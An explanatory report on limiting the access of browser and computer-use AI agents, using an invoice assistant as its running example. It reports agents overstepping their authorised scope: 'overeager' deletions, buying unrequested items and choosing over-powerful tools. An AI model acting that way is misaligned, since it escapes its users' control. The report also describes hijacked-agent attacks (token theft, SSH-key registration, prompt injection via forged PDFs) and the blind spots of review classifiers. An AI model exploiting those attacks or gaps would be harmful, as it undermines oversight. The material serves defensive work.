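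### The 50-dollar limit

Meng and colleagues work through a request to view an Amazon cart and check out if the total is under 50 dollars. The policy model selects two permissions, one to view the cart and one to place an order if the total does not exceed a maximum, which the model sets to 50.

When the agent presses the order button, CELLMATE needs the total, which appears on the checkout page but not in the order request. The browser discards that page before sending the request, so the extension watches the place on the page where the sitemap says the total will be and saves the latest value. When the order request arrives, the extension runs a short function that compares the saved total with the spending limit. It allows a $49 cart and blocks a $51 cart.

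The saved total can be out of date. An agent might raise the quantity from one to three and press the order button before the page shows the new price. The extension would then check the old price. Amazon prevents this by disabling its checkout button while it recalculates. For websites that don't, the researchers put a small program between the agent and the browser to slow down rapid changes.

Even when the policy checks the correct total, a limit of $50 per order doesn't cap overall spending, because it doesn't limit the number of orders. A hijacked agent could place two $49 orders, and both would pass even though the user would have spent $98. CELLMATE's extension therefore counts matching requests, saves the count in the browser's storage and gives it to the policy at each check, so the rule becomes "at most $50, and only once".

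The counter is better suited to limiting an agent to a single purchase than to enforcing a shopping budget. It would refuse a $20 order after a $25 one, even though a running total would allow both because they add up to less than $50. Because CELLMATE counts requests, an order that the shop rejected for a mistyped card number might also use up the one attempt.

For the invoice assistant, a limit on the number of reminders may be more useful than a price limit. If a policy had allowed at most 20 reminders per run, the misread date would have caused 20 false late-fee notices to restaurants instead of 600.

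### Tests of CELLMATE

Meng and colleagues tested policy selection on 209 tasks from shopping, travel and code-hosting websites. Two researchers had independently identified the smallest correct set of policies for each task. GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each chose exactly that set in at least 94% of the tasks in every category. At 94%, an office that gave its agent 20 tasks a day would see roughly one wrong choice a day. Newer models would probably do better.

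The mistakes had different consequences. One model left out permission to rename a list it had just created, so the task would have stopped halfway. Another error gave the agent more permissions than it needed, because the policy descriptions were unclear about which steps were optional. A third confused a wish list with a shopping cart. On the 32 shopping tasks that also required a value such as a price limit or quantity, the models got both the policies and the values right in 81% to 97% of cases. Users can correct errors in the confirmation dialog if they read it.

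The researchers tested CELLMATE on GitLab. They first tried the existing attacks in a benchmark called WASP, but these were too weak to be informative. Even without CELLMATE, they succeeded less than 17% of the time against OpenAI's o1 and less than 7% against the other models. To test the worst case, the researchers then wrote 12 scripts that behaved like a completely hijacked agent. The attacks included stealing access tokens, deleting projects and registering an attacker's SSH key. The user's actual tasks were to comment on an issue and to upvote it, so the active policies allowed only reading and writing issues. CELLMATE blocked all 12 attacks.

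All of those attacks needed an action outside the policies, so the result is good evidence that the extension enforces its rules but weak evidence of how much real harm it would prevent. Meng and colleagues left out WASP's attacks on Reddit because posting a comment was a legitimate action and only the content was harmful. CELLMATE doesn't assess whether content is harmful, so an assistant with permission to send reminders could write anything in them. It also doesn't track whether something the agent read on a malicious page influenced a later request.

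CELLMATE slows browsing only slightly. A sequence of 11 page visits took 13.93 seconds without it, 14.94 seconds with a sitemap of 100 entries and 16.02 seconds with 300. The added delay of 7.25% to 15% is less than a fifth of a second per visit, which a user waiting for a language model will hardly notice.

CELLMATE has larger gaps in coverage. Some web applications keep a connection open through WebSockets, typically for live updates. The messages often use the application's own format, and CELLMATE has no general way to read them. The design also assumes that no other extension interferes with requests, and that the agent cannot change the browser's settings, read local files or open the developer tools. Company administrators can enforce much of this, but most home users won't.

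CELLMATE's dependence on website owners is probably its biggest obstacle. Where a sitemap is incomplete or wrong, the agent has only the protection it would have had without CELLMATE. Owners also have to update the sitemap when they move a function to a new address. Meng and colleagues compare the work to writing documentation for programmers and argue that owners want to protect their users. They doubt that websites will soon adopt a rival approach, in which each site offers agents a formal set of tools, because most websites took about two decades to adopt encrypted connections. The same doubt applies to sitemaps, although outsiders can write a sitemap more easily than they can add tools to someone else's site.

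Google has been pursuing a rival approach, in which site authors label functions on their pages with descriptions and required inputs so that automated software can call them directly. Bokan (2025) proposed this in *Intent to Prototype*, and InfoQ (2026) reports that Google's Chrome team announced WebMCP, an interface of this kind for browser agents, at its 2026 developer conference. It is much easier to write a rule about a tool named "send reminder" than about a click. But a website may rely on people to follow rules that its software doesn't enforce, and InfoQ warns that an agent can expose such gaps. For example, everyone in the billing office may know that only the owner approves refunds over $500, even though the refund button works for anybody.

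### Settings for administrators

Companies that manage their employees' browsers can set some limits without waiting for website owners. Chrome has long let administrators keep general lists of blocked and permitted addresses, as Google's *Allow or block access to websites* explains. These lists also apply to the employee, so blocking the bank's website to protect it from an agent would keep the manager out too. Google recommends a filtering proxy or extension to companies that need something stronger.

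Google's *Gemini in Chrome* names three policies specifically for auto browse. One controls the feature itself, and the other two set the addresses where the agent may and may not act. The billing office could allow the agent to act only in the billing application and the mail site, without restricting the manager's own browsing. Unlike Chrome's gating function, such a list doesn't depend on a model's judgement of what is relevant. But the list is the same for every task, so the assistant could still send email during a task that only required it to read an invoice.

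Google's undated guide also has a note that auto browse is not available to managed users, whereas Berschadski described employees using it in August 2026. The note may be outdated, but an office should check whether the feature is available before planning around these policies.

Berschadski describes two further controls. Chrome applies an employee's access limits to the agent, so the agent cannot export data that the employee may not export. This changes little for the invoice assistant, because the manager it works for is an administrator. Chrome's browsing history also labels pages the agent visited in the background as agent actions. After a false bank change, that label could help the office find out whether a person or the assistant opened the page.

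### Uploads, downloads and the clipboard

An upload button normally lets the user pick any file on the computer. With a dedicated transfer folder, the agent can pick only files that someone has put there to be sent, and its downloads go to a similar folder. The VM in the billing office already works this way, and so does a remote browser, because someone has to copy files into it.

Chrome has parts of such a control. Two options that are on by default in Chromium's code appear from their names to block one kind of file window while an agent is working, and to let the user choose where to save a download. The blocked window is part of a feature that lets websites ask for direct access to files or folders. Ordinary upload buttons use a different mechanism, so blocking that window does not confine the agent to a transfer folder.

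The next control is a list of places where the agent may send files. Chrome's read-writable set does this roughly, since an agent cannot upload anything to a site where it may not click. But if the set includes the mail site, the agent can send an invoice to a competitor as easily as to the right restaurant. A finer rule would have to check the recipient, much as CELLMATE checks the total on a checkout page.

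Browsers can scan both the data an agent sends and the pages it opens. Berschadski says that the paid version of Chrome Enterprise inspects the data agents move and blocks attempts to send confidential, personal or financial data to public language models. The assistant's work is mostly sending financial data to customers, so a rule against sending any financial data would stop most of its work. Parker describes a check of every page for prompt injection, alongside Chrome's existing scam detection. Chromium also has an option, on by default, that stops agents from opening dangerous types of content.

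A quarantine would hold each download in a folder where nothing can run it until a scan or a person clears it. It should also block automatic opening, because a malicious file can do damage as soon as a program opens it. Neither Berschadski nor Google's guide to Gemini in Chrome describes a quarantine for an agent's downloads or a rule against opening them, so the billing office would have to set these up in its VM. A malware scanner would still pass a PDF with a false account number, because the file contains no malware.

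An agent can use the clipboard to move data out without a file. It could copy a restaurant's discount from one tab and paste it into a message in another, or paste a password that the manager had copied a minute earlier. Chrome's data controls let administrators restrict copying and pasting between sites, and Google's *Chrome Enterprise and Education release notes* list support for restricting dragging too, which would otherwise easily bypass the rule. But an agent can also read the discount on one page and type it on the next, which a clipboard rule wouldn't block. To prevent that, the browser would have to keep the first page from the model or recognise the discount in the outgoing message.

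## Starting with read-only access and widening it in steps

A SaaS provider's server makes the final check on every request. It uses the cookie or token to find the account, looks up what that account may do, and carries out the request or refuses it. If the invoice assistant logs in as a user who cannot edit bank details, the server will refuse to save the false account number from a supplier's PDF, whether the request comes from a click, a script or a thief using a copied cookie on another computer. A VM or a browser extension can stop only the requests that pass through it.

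For this reason, some engineers treat the account's permissions as the main limit on an agent in SaaS applications. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, argues that an agent cannot misuse a credential it does not have, however well it reasons. Anthropic notes that a firm can deploy an agent with read-only access to a database far more widely than one that can change live data.

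In a read-only start, the agent is at first allowed to look at data but not to change, send or delete it. The office adds permissions as it learns how the agent behaves. These limits rely on the provider's checks. Some web applications hide a button from restricted users but still accept the request that the button would send, so someone should log in with the agent's account and try the forbidden actions before relying on the restrictions.

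### Where to set read-only access

Access to files on the user's computer can be limited by folder. Anthropic's Cowork offers three modes: read-only, read-write, and read-write without deletion. The third suits a folder of finished documents, but an agent with write access can usually still overwrite a file's contents, so the office still needs backup copies.

If a firm runs its own database, an administrator can create a user that can run queries but not add, change or delete rows. Customers of a SaaS application rarely get direct access to its database, so they have to use the application's own roles, such as "viewer" or "bookkeeper", which apply to whoever logs in through the browser.

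Programs that connect through an API usually get their permissions through OAuth, a standard that lets a user authorise a program without giving it a password. The program requests named permissions, called scopes, and if the user agrees, the provider issues a token tied to those scopes. According to Xero's *Granular Scopes*, a guide for developers connecting to its accounting software, a call outside the granted scopes returns an error. Scopes don't restrict an agent that uses the manager's browser session, because that session has the permissions of the manager's role.

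The office can also switch off write actions in the connector that links the agent to the service. *Agentao* (2026) describes agent software that labels each tool as read-only or not. Its read-only mode blocks every tool not labeled read-only. In the next mode, the agent may edit files within a project but has to ask before running broad commands.

A read-only setting in a connector is weaker than a read-only scope if the connector's token can still write, because a flaw in the connector could expose that token. In the forum thread *How to set Gmail OAuth for ONLY READ?*, a user of the automation tool n8n wanted read-only access to Gmail, but the built-in connector also asked for permission to modify and compose mail. Another user suggested a custom connection that requested only the read-only scope.

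### Permissions in mail and accounting software

Gmail and Microsoft's mail service divide the assistant's work differently:

| Action | Gmail scope | Microsoft permission |
|---|---|---|
| Read messages | gmail.readonly | Mail.Read |
| Write drafts | gmail.compose, which also allows sending | Mail.ReadWrite, which also allows deletion but not sending |
| Send messages | gmail.send | Mail.Send |
| Change mailbox settings | gmail.settings.basic | MailboxSettings.ReadWrite |

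Google's scope for managing drafts also permits sending, so an office that uses Gmail cannot limit the agent to drafts by scope alone. It could put a small program between the agent and Gmail that holds the token and offers only a "create draft" function, but then that program, rather than Google's server, enforces the limit. Microsoft separates drafting from sending in its own permissions. It describes *Mail.ReadWrite.Shared*, the version of the permission that includes shared mailboxes, as not including sending.

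A program with Microsoft's ordinary permission to write email can currently alter drafts and also the text of messages that someone has already received, such as a supplier's email containing bank details. According to Microsoft's *Upcoming Breaking Changes to Modifying Sensitive Email Properties via Graph API* (2026), this will end on December 31, 2026. After that, a program will need a stronger permission and an administrator's consent to change the subject, body or recipients of anything but a draft.

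The assistant doesn't need access to mailbox settings. Those settings include filters, and a filter could hide a restaurant's complaints about a wrong invoice for weeks.

Accounting software used to offer much coarser permissions. A Xero user complained in *Create more granular accounting scopes* that letting a program create sales invoices also meant giving it access to all bank transactions. Xero has required narrower scopes for new apps since March 2, 2026, and older apps have until September 2027 to switch. Apideck's *Xero Scopes* lists the replacements, which include separate scopes for invoices, payments and bank transactions. The invoice scope still covers credit notes, which reduce what a customer owes, so an assistant that can create invoices may also be able to cancel a customer's debt.

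An app can keep its old, broad access after a service introduces narrower scopes. Xero's scopes are additive, so an app that a customer authorises again with a narrow scope keeps the broad one too. HubSpot, which makes customer-records software, began splitting its remaining combined read-and-write scopes on September 8, 2026. The recommended option in HubSpot's *Update your app to granular scopes* preserves the app's existing access, and a developer who wants to reduce it must choose the scopes by hand.

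### A separate identity for the agent

If the assistant uses the manager's login, it has all the manager's permissions, and the office cannot shut it out without locking out the manager too. The application's logs will also list everything the assistant does under the manager's name. A separate account solves all three problems. In the billing application, it can be an ordinary second user with a restricted role.

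That role should exclude settings, sharing and user management, even if the office later lets the assistant edit invoices. An assistant that can invite users could create an administrator account and use it to bypass every other limit. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to bar agents from changing their own privileges.

Microsoft Entra, which many companies use to manage logins, has a special type of account for agents. Administrators cannot make such an agent a Global Administrator or give it control over all user accounts, but they can make it an Exchange Administrator, with power over the company's email system. Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026) reports that, in an attempt to assign 1,041 permissions to agent identities, Microsoft blocked 97 and allowed 944. Administrators therefore still have to choose an agent's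 permissions carefully.

Microsoft advises administrators to start with a list of essential scopes and add to it as needed. Its "all allowed scopes" option automatically gives agents created from a shared template any scope later granted to the template. This is convenient for a company with hundreds of agents, but it widens their access without a separate decision about each one. Agents can also request more access themselves, so the office should require a person to approve those requests.

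Microsoft's agent identities don't yet suit every computer-use agent. In its list of known issues from the preview, Microsoft said that an agent identity could not use its sign-in pages, and so could not log in to websites by single sign-on. It told developers to use APIs instead. An assistant that works by clicking would need an ordinary user account. Microsoft's audit logs also don't distinguish agent identities from other kinds by default, so an administrator has to look up the identifiers.

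If the agent has a separate account, the office must also decide whose authority it uses. Microsoft distinguishes delegated permissions, which let an agent act for one user within that user's access, from application permissions, which can cover the whole organisation. An application permission to send mail could let the assistant send from every employee's mailbox, although administrators can restrict it to named ones. An agent with broad permissions of its own can also become a "confused deputy", meaning that someone with less access, such as a junior employee, could use it to do things their own account forbids. The safest rule is to allow an action only if both the agent and the person asking have permission for it. Anthropic has not settled whether agents should have their own identity or inherit the user's, and suggests the answer may be a blend.

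If a token expires after an hour, a thief who steals it can use it for at most an hour. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend credentials that expire when the job is done, with powerful ones issued only when the agent needs them. An assistant that works overnight on short-lived tokens needs new ones, and whatever renews them should sit outside the agent's sandbox, because otherwise the thief can renew them too.

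### The advice of six cyber agencies

On May 1, 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies published guidance that supports starting with limited access. One of its invented scenarios resembles the billing office. A company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, when it installs the agent. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses and gains the agent's permissions. The attacker then changes contracts and approves payments. These actions trigger no alerts because they appear in the logs as a trusted agent's normal work.

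The agencies recommend phased deployment, in which an organisation gradually increases an agent's access and autonomy while people continue to oversee it. It should keep evaluating the agent and take access away after failures. Rules should also automatically restrict the agent's permissions as soon as it behaves unexpectedly. The agencies also want the system to check permission at every request, since an attacker can exploit an approval that was correct at start-up but no longer is.

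The agencies' rule that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks is hard to reconcile with a series of steps that ends in sending invoices or paying suppliers. Even the first step is doubtful, because customers' private discounts are sensitive. The rule is most naturally read as a limit that should stay until security practices and standards mature, and the agencies give no date for that. The rule says "only", and the agencies want controls that stop an agent approved for low-risk work from moving into riskier work by itself. It could also be read as advice about where to begin, since the guidance's conclusion recommends starting with low-risk tasks and other passages explain how to get human approval for high-impact actions.

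Anthropic has widened access much faster. In May 2026 it wrote that it routinely gave Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have refused to do a year earlier. It thinks the benefits of using capable agents justify the risk if products can limit the damage. But Anthropic sells agents and has security engineers who can watch them. A kitchen-equipment supplier with one office manager has more reason to follow the agencies' advice.

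### Four stages for the invoice assistant

The agencies don't specify what an agent must achieve before it gets more access. The billing office could use these tests:

| Stage | What the account may do | Test for promotion | Trigger for demotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | View invoices, customers and one mailbox | 300 invoices in a row with the right customer, amount and date, and no planted trick followed | The assistant opens records unrelated to its task |
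| Draft | Also create drafts that a person must send or save | 300 drafts that staff accept without correcting the recipient, amount or date | A draft contains another customer's data |
| Write to reversible fields | Also edit internal notes, categories and reminder dates | 300 correct edits, and a successful trial of restoring old values | An edit that the office cannot undo |
| Send or pay | Also send up to 20 reminders per run to existing contacts, with payments as a separate permission | None, as this is the last stage | A message to the wrong company, or any attempt to pay a new bank account |

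In the first stage, the assistant records in a file the entries it would have made, and a person compares them with the real ones. If the assistant makes a serious mistake with probability *p* on each invoice, the chance of seeing none in *n* invoices is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, so after 300 faultless invoices the office can be fairly confident that the rate of serious mistakes is below 1%. After 50, it could rule out only rates above about 6%. At 40 invoices a day, 300 would take about eight working days.

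This calculation applies only if future invoices resemble the ones in the test. An attacker's invoice won't resemble them, so the office should plant some PDFs with false bank details and hidden instructions among the real ones. Catching these is weaker evidence than handling ordinary invoices correctly, because a real attacker can keep trying new wording. The office should also repeat the tests whenever it switches models.

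In the third stage, an edit may have effects that can't be undone even if the application keeps the old value. Changing a due date, for example, could automatically trigger a late-fee notice, which the office cannot take back. Before allowing edits to a field, someone should change it on a test customer and see whether the application sends anything. The customer's email address should stay off the list of editable fields even if the application keeps old values, because the next invoice would go to the new address.

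The firm should not grant permission to send and permission to pay together in the fourth stage. A mistaken reminder is embarrassing, but a mistaken payment may be impossible to recover. In software like Xero, the firm can grant the invoice scope without the payments scope. Given the agencies' advice, a small firm would do well to let the assistant prepare payments and have a person make them.

If something goes wrong, the office should reduce the assistant's access before working out the cause, by lowering the account's role and cancelling its existing tokens. Xero's scopes accumulate, so approving a narrower set doesn't remove the earlier ones, and the office would probably have to remove the connection and authorise it again. Requests the provider refuses can serve as an early warning. If the server rejects an attempt to save new bank details, nothing has changed, but the office knows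 that the assistant tried.

### Leaks and side effects from reading

Read-only access stops an assistant from changing records but not from disclosing them. An assistant that can read the price list and send data out by any route can leak the discounts. The attack on Cowork through Anthropic's own servers required only these two abilities.

*Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) sorts the 69 tools in AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel and banking tasks for testing agents against prompt injection. It counts 44 as local reads, such as looking up a calendar, 24 as writes or outward actions, and one as a tool that fetches web pages. The paper's system lets local reads pass without a check, on the grounds that a read prompted by an attacker does no harm until the agent writes or sends something. It still checks web fetches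 because web addresses can carry data out.

That reasoning holds only if the office blocks or checks every route by which data could leave. A read-only role in the billing application does not stop the assistant from typing a discount into a form on another website, so the office also needs the network limits on the VM. It can also reduce the amount of data the assistant could leak. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues for limiting reading wherever data is sensitive, and for setting those limits separately from limits on writing. The assistant's role could show invoices but hide the price list and block bulk exports. Its mailbox should receive only supplier invoices, because a manager's mailbox also gets login codes and password-reset links that could open other accounts.

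A read-only assistant can also do harm through the people who trust it. If it summarises the forged PDF as "supplier has changed banks", the manager may enter the false account number. The assistant's role and scopes would not prevent this, because the manager is allowed to make the change. The office needs a rule that someone phones the supplier before changing the account number, using a phone number from an earlier invoice.

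An agent can change things just by reading. Opening an email in a browser usually marks it as read, and a colleague may then assume that somebody has dealt with it. Opening a link in an email can confirm a subscription or approve a request. A billing provider's read-only setting has no effect on links to other companies' websites. Reading mail through an API with a read-only scope avoids marking it as read, and limiting the agent to a short list of permitted websites reduces the risk from links.

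### When no permission fits the task

An office that wants to grant an agent the least access may find that no option is clearly the smallest. Xu (2026) studied this problem in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, using Google's and Microsoft's tables of the operations each permission allows. Xu counts one grant as smaller than another only if its operations are a subset of the other's. A task has a single smallest grant if all the operations in one sufficient grant are also in every other sufficient grant.

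For 3.2% of the Google tasks and about 30% of the Microsoft tasks, there was no such grant. For example, to read the description of a project in BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service, a program can use either a BigQuery scope that covers 286 operations in 10 services, including writes, or a general read-only scope that covers 565 operations in 27 services. The read-only scope suits a firm worried about damage better, while the BigQuery scope might suit one worried about leaks. Xu generated the tasks from the structure of the tables, so the percentages don't show how often an office would face this choice.

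A simple risk score can hide differences in how much a permission gives access to. Microsoft gives most of its permissions a level from 1 to 4. For one task, the choice was between two level 4 permissions, one of which reached 355 endpoints (the addresses at which programs call the service) and the other 11.

Agents are only partly reliable at choosing their own permissions. Xu asked six frontier models to choose from lists of grants that were all sufficient for the task. The models avoided plainly excessive grants in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions. But in 22.1% of decisions, they picked a grant that another option matched or beat on all four of Xu's risk measures, which counted operations, writes, services and administrative functions. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a less encouraging test of tool choice across 544 scenarios, in which six of the 11 agents chose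 a tool with more power than necessary in over 30% of cases. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to the person who approves the grant.

Even a well-chosen role usually leaves out important details. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) separates permission to use a tool from permission to use it with a particular recipient, amount or file. A billing application may let a user send reminders, but it will seldom have a role that limits them to restaurants that are overdue. Rules on individual requests, like CELLMATE's, can add some of this detail in the browser.

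### The cost in unfinished work

An assistant that can only read saves the office less time, since a person still has to enter each invoice. Its work also gets worse if it can read too little. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes one company's account of using agents internally for a year, in which overly tight permissions left the agents reasoning from incomplete information. An invoice assistant that cannot see yesterday's payments will draft reminders to restaurants that have already paid.

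*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* proposes a read-only identity for ordinary work and a second, narrower identity that carries out approved changes. For book-keeping, the assistant would read the whole payment history and propose an entry, and a separate program with permission only to create invoices would save it. The part of the system that reads suppliers' PDFs would then have no write permission, although a false amount could still get through, as with Sandlock's stages.

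A more ambitious approach is to set new permissions for each task. Christodorescu and colleagues show why this is difficult with the example of a user who asks an agent to comment on a GitLab issue and then to summarise it. Only the first task requires permission to write a comment. The system could clear the agent's memory and work out new permissions from the second request, but the agent would lose what it had learned. If the system keeps the memory, text from an untrusted page may influence the new permissions.

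Noyan measured the benefits and drawbacks of per-task permissions using 600 written tasks for an imaginary company with six departments. Noyan weighted the most dangerous of the 15 possible permissions three times as heavily as the least dangerous. Compared with granting every permission, limiting each agent to its department's role reduced the weighted access by 27.9%. Adding a small language model that read each task and predicted the permissions it needed raised the reduction to 84.4%.

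However, 21% of the 100 test tasks lacked at least one permission they required. In an office that gives its agent 20 tasks a day, about four would stop or wait for someone to grant more access. Claude Haiku 4.5, an older and inexpensive model, reduced the figure to 11%, but it gave unnecessary permissions in 42% of tasks, compared with 23% for the small model. Before the experiment, Noyan had set a standard for use in a real company, which included denying needed permissions in fewer than 10% of tasks. Neither model met the standard at any setting, though newer models might. The 84.4% figure also overstates the benefit somewhat, because it counts every permission removed, including those the task needed.

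Noyan also tried fixed bans on risky combinations of permissions. The bans added no measurable protection while the small model was working. Without the model, they removed 11.5 to 13.6% of the weighted access in three departments and blocked 6 to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks.

The invoice assistant does the same few jobs every day, so it can probably avoid most of this trouble. The office can write one role for recording invoices and another for reminders, then add any missing access when a task fails during the first week. An assistant that the manager keeps giving new kinds of work would either need a broad role or often have to ask for more permission.

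## Approval of actions by a person or a second model

An account role can allow or forbid the invoice assistant to delete drafts, but it cannot limit deletion to the drafts that nobody needs. If the manager tells the assistant to "clear out the old drafts", the billing provider receives the same kind of request whether the assistant is deleting an abandoned draft or one of the forty awaiting a colleague's signature. Telling them apart requires some knowledge of what the drafts are for. This is the main argument for having a person, or a model that has read the user's instructions, review an agent's actions before they take effect.

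Fixed rules also can't cover every task. A ban on deleting more than ten records at once would protect most of the forty drafts, but it would also stop the assistant when the manager wants to remove 300 duplicates. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, includes several accounts of agents that stayed inside the permitted workspace but did more than the user had asked.

### Forms of supervision

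The strictest form is approval of every step, which Claude Code at first required for everything except reading.

In a lighter form of approval, the agent asks for confirmation only before consequential actions. According to Parker, Chrome's agent needs the user's consent before it opens any site on a fixed list of sensitive sites, such as banks, and before it signs in with a stored password. The agent "will try to pause" before purchases, payments and messages, and either get permission or ask the user to complete the step.

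A user can also watch the agent and interrupt it. Chrome lists each step in a work log and lets the user pause the task, stop it or take over. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people who supervised a screen-operating agent fell for manipulative page designs less often in 14 of 16 tasks. But eight participants described switching between the agent's written plan and its actions on the screen, and they often missed actions. Interrupting the agent stops only later actions, so it can't recall a reminder the agent has already sent to a restaurant.

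Finally, a second model can review actions. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe a mode of OpenAI's Codex in which a separate agent approves or denies actions that cross the sandbox's boundary. *Auto-review* warns that the reviewer evaluates only these actions. If the billing application is inside the boundary, the assistant could save a false account number there without review.

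Developers mix these forms. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) found that they also set limits in advance, plan the work with the agent and review it afterwards.

### What a 93% approval rate means

Claude Code's users approved about 93% of its permission prompts, which is the best-known evidence against step-by-step approval. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the figure as 97%.

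Neither number measures how many approvals were mistakes. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 10 are harmful, and the user approves 930. The 70 rejected requests could include all 10 harmful ones or none of them, and the approval rate would be 93% either way. Since most requests are routine, even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them.

Anthropic has some evidence that people pay more attention when they review a whole plan than when they review individual permission requests. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of individual requests. But a plan also contains more to disagree with, and a user may reject a safe one because it would take too long.

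Experienced users approve more actions automatically, but they also interrupt the agent more often. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new Claude Code users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. After roughly 750 sessions, the share was above 40%. Over the same range, interruptions rose from about 5% to 9% of work steps. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. The figures are consistent with that, but they don't show whether the interruptions came in time. *Let the Agent Do It?* adds that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver instead of growing trust.

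### Tests with planted actions

A better test plants an action that the reviewer should reject. Anthropic commissioned one with 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on coding tasks in an artificial environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's model reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

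The testers had nothing of their own to lose, so the study probably understates how carefully people guard their own files. Anthropic also published it to justify replacing human approval as the default. Even so, fatigue or habit probably contributed to the decline over a session.

People did much better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). Each of 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond the assigned task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these excessive actions. When a model approved some actions itself and referred the rest to the participant, 53.9% were blocked. The model referred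 all seven excessive actions, so a person approved every one that went through.

A third group first wrote standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions themselves during the day. They then approved 67% of the excessive actions they saw, compared with 40% in the group that reviewed every action by hand.

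The rule-writers were more permissive than the first group, even though they saw about 11 prompts each and the first group saw 18. This complicates the usual account of approval fatigue, because it suggests that reducing the number of prompts, as Claude Code's sandbox did, may not be enough to make people careful. Yan's comparison has weaknesses, because the rule-writers saw only the actions that their own rules sent back to them, and Yan recruited some of them separately. A person might also welcome some of the "excessive" actions, such as calling the airport to confirm the flight, which most participants in every group allowed.

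### Chrome's critic and Claude Code's auto mode

Using a second model as the reviewer avoids the fatigue a person might feel after 50 prompts, but the text that misled the agent might also mislead the reviewer. Google and Anthropic both address this by restricting what the reviewing model can read.

In Chrome, a separate model called the User Alignment Critic checks whether each action proposed by the planning model serves the user's goal. It receives only metadata about the action and, like the function that approves origins, no unfiltered web content. If the critic vetoes an action, it gives the planner feedback, and after repeated failures the planner can return control to the user. Parker gives no error rates.

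If the manager asks the invoice assistant to record an invoice, the critic has good reason to veto a change of bank details. But if the manager asks the assistant to update a supplier's details from an email, a false account number fits the request, and any evidence of forgery is in the email, which the critic cannot read.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar reviewer for commands. File reads and edits within the project folder pass without review. A classifier checks shell commands, web requests and most other actions in two stages:

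1. A fast filter answers yes or no and errs towards blocking.
2. If the filter objects, the model examines the same material again and reasons before deciding.

The classifier reads the user's messages and Claude's proposed actions. It doesn't see Claude's explanations, because they could persuade it to make a bad decision. It also doesn't see the results of earlier actions, because they might contain an attacker's text. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks a person, or ends the session if it is running without a user interface.

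Edits to project files can skip the review because programmers normally keep every earlier version. Office folders often have no such history, so skipping the review would be riskier there.

In Anthropic's first tests, the two stages together blocked 0.4% of 10,000 harmless real actions. They caught about 83% of 52 real "overeager" actions, in which Claude had tried to do more than the user authorised. Because this sample was so small, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a user's request to "clean up" a proposed code change doesn't clearly permit overwriting its history.

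### A thousand actions

Suppose 10 of an agent's 1,000 actions are harmful. At the first published rates, auto mode would stop about eight of the 10 and let about two through. It would also block about four of the 990 harmless actions, so roughly a third of its 12 blocks would be mistakes.

The calculation assumes that harmful actions resemble the 52 in Anthropic's set and that harmless ones resemble its employees' coding work. The share of harmful actions is invented and strongly affects the result. If only one action in 1,000 were harmful, about five in six blocks would be mistakes.

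If a reviewer independently has an 83% chance of catching each harmful action, the chance that at least one of the 10 gets through is 1 − 0.83¹⁰, or about 84%. At the 89% catch rate in the study of testers, it would still be 69%. A reviewer therefore reduces the number of accidents, but the account's permissions still have to limit the damage each one can do.

Newer results are better. Anthropic improved the classifier after Apollo Research, a safety company, attacked it, and the miss rate on Apollo's artificial attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Seriously harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. Users chose their own mode, though, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

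In a prompt injection test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 attempts succeeded against its newest Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's reviewer. Most of the Claude result comes from the models themselves, because attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time without auto mode's classifier.

Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that later versions start interactive sessions in auto mode on every plan. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps, whose users are less likely to be programmers. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

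### What the reviewer needs to know

Results were much worse in independent tests where the user's request was vague. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, ran three coding agents on 128 tasks such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. The requests deliberately left the permitted targets unclear. In one, the user asked the agent to remove old test files, and it proposed deleting another person's. Claude Code's reviewer approved 54% of the actions that went beyond the permitted targets, Qwen Code's approved 80% and Codex's approved 93%.

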